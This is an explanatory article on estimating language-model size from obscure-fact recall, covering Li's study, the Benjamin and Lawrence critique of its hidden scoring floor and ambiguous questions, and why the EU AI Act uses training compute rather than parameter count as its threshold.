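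The revised version covers 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. The average score rises by about 16 percentage points with every tenfold increase in total parameters, and size explains 91% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.910). The first version reported an R² of 0.917 for 89 models.

Among mixture-of-experts models, total parameter count predicts recall better than active parameter count, with an R² of 0.67 versus 0.41 in the revised version and 0.79 versus 0.51 in the first. This fits how these models work, since an expert that is idle for one token can still hold facts the model needs for another.

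Part of the gap in R² between total and active parameter counts is a statistical effect. Benjamin and Lawrence point out that most of the active counts lie between about 10 and 40 billion, and that a narrow range lowers R². When they compared prediction errors instead, the active count was only about 13% worse. The total count still did better in other comparisons. In one, a sparse model with 600 billion total parameters recalled about as much as a dense model of the same size.

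Li also tested whether newer models know more than older ones of the same size. The table uses the revised version and compares his questions with four established tests. SimpleQA consists of short factual questions, and MMLU-Pro is a harder form of MMLU.

| Test | Open models compared | R² with size | Change in score per month at fixed size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li's obscure facts | 93 | 0.910 | +0.09 points |
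| SimpleQA | 10 | 0.904 | +0.03 points |
| MMLU | 30 | 0.705 | +0.58 points |
| MMLU-Pro | 25 | 0.689 | +0.82 points |
| GPQA Diamond | 30 | 0.520 | +1.99 points |

Models of the same size gained about 24 points a year on the difficult science questions of GPQA Diamond. On Li's questions, the gain was too small to distinguish from zero, although the densing law implies about 1.3 points a month. Li overstates this result in calling it a falsification of the law, because Xiao and colleagues measured mainly reasoning, mathematics and programming. Both results can be true if better training improves a model's skills without increasing the number of facts it can store.

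### Hidden floors and ambiguous questions

Because recall closely follows size in open models, Li used it to estimate the size of closed ones. Li first estimated that GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters and Claude Opus 4.6 had 5.3 trillion, and these numbers spread widely on Twitter. Benjamin and Lawrence then reran the analysis with Li's published code and found two serious problems.

One problem was a hidden floor in the scoring. Each wrong answer subtracted a point, so a small model that guessed at the hard questions could score below zero on a whole level. The paper stated that such scores stayed negative, but the code raised them to zero. Without the floor, the average for models below 1 billion parameters drops from about 0.05 to −0.39, while the average for models above 500 billion drops by only 0.06. The floor therefore made the line relating score to size too flat, so a slightly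 higher score implied a much larger model.

The other problem was the questions. Benjamin and Lawrence flagged 131 of the 1,400 as ambiguous or wrong, most of them difficult. A quarter of the questions about computer scientists used a name that several established researchers share. Another question asked which country Cape Simpson is in, and the only accepted answer was Greenland, although Alaska and Antarctica also have capes of that name.

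After they corrected both problems, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell to about 1.5 trillion parameters. They take this as evidence that the method is too sensitive to such choices, not as the model's true size. For the closely related GPT-5.5 Pro, their 90% interval is 0.26 to 8.4 trillion.

The relation between recall and size held up much better. R² fell to 0.815 without the floor, but scores still rose steadily with the logarithm of total parameters in both dense and sparse models. Release date still made no difference, even after adjusting for differences between developers and model families.

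Li accepted the criticism and replied that his AI agent and Claude Code had produced the paper, code and questions in about four days, and that nobody had reviewed them before he posted the paper. He listed twelve combinations of scoring rules and comparison models, with estimates for GPT-5.5 ranging from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters. He concluded that "no single point estimate is honest" and that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models.

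The revised version drops the penalty for wrong answers, which makes the floor irrelevant, and leaves out 89 flawed questions. It estimates GPT-5.5 at 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. It estimates Claude Fable 5 at 3.5 trillion, with an interval of 1.1 to 11.2 trillion, which is too wide to confirm or rule out the rumored 5 trillion. The same line gives GPT-4o about 390 billion parameters, roughly twice what Epoch AI estimated from price and speed.

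A single estimate can be far from a model's true size. For DeepSeek V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, the method gives an estimate of 2.2 trillion when the model reasons before answering and only 181 billion when it does not. Estimates for cautious models are also likely to be too low, because declining to answer gets the same score as not knowing.

### Training compute as the rival measure

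Training compute predicts capability better than parameter count does because it also depends on the amount of training text. Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B are the same size, but Llama 3 70B took far more compute to train and scored almost 80% on MMLU, compared with 69% for Llama 2 70B.

Compute does not record how well a developer used it, though, as the results of LLaMA-13B and Chinchilla show.

Lawmakers have nevertheless preferred compute to parameter counts. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took a total of more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission and meet additional duties, such as assessing serious risks and reporting incidents. It can argue that its model does not pose such risks despite the compute.

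Compute has practical advantages as a legal threshold. Developers can calculate it before a run starts, from the number of chips and the planned duration, but they get test scores only afterwards. Large training runs are also expensive, so a high threshold spares most small companies and universities. A parameter threshold would depend much more on design choices, as the following models show.

| Model | Total parameters | Training compute | Above 10²⁵ FLOP |
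|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 1.04 trillion | 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | no |
| Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | no |
| GPT-4 | 1.8 trillion, reported | 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, estimated | yes |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | yes |

A threshold of 1 trillion total parameters would cover Kimi K2 but not Llama 3.1 405B, which took almost 13 times as much compute to train. It would also cover Alibaba's M6-10T from 2021, whose abilities were very limited. Parameter count is still one of several criteria in the EU AI Act, along with dataset size and test results, that the Commission can use to designate a model below the compute threshold.

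As methods improve, models below a fixed compute threshold can become much more capable, but nobody can say precisely how much. If the compute needed for a given loss keeps halving every 8 months, a developer in December 2026 will need about an eleventh of the compute that the same loss required when the Act entered into force in August 2024. With halving times of 5 or 14 months, the developer would need about a fiftieth or a quarter, respectively.

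### Reinforcement learning and run-time reasoning

Training compute has also become harder to interpret since developers began to rely on reinforcement learning. The scaling laws of 2020 and 2022 describe how well a model predicts text, not how much it improves when it writes solutions to problems and learns from the ones that succeed. GPT-5 was much better than GPT-4.5 at mathematics and programming, although its main training run used less compute.

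The 6ND formula leaves out the compute used for reinforcement learning, which outsiders can easily miss. If a model the size of Kimi K2 wrote 1 trillion tokens during reinforcement learning, at 10 operations per active parameter for each token, that would add about 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP, or 11% of the main training run. The AI Act's preamble counts all the compute that developers use to improve a model before release, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic data, but regulators usually have to get those figures from the developer.

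Measures of training compute don't cover the reasoning a model does when someone uses it. MIRI's comparison on GPQA Diamond suggests that a model below a legal threshold can match one above it by reasoning for longer. For this reason, Xiao and colleagues proposed that a future version of their density measure compare run-time compute instead of parameters.

Longer reasoning improves factual recall much less. Li compared 30 pairs of models with and without it and found an average gain of 2.3 points on his questions. Reasoning can help a model retrieve a fact it has stored, but it cannot supply a missing one. A search tool can supply missing facts, so a big model's larger memory matters most when the model has to answer without looking anything up.
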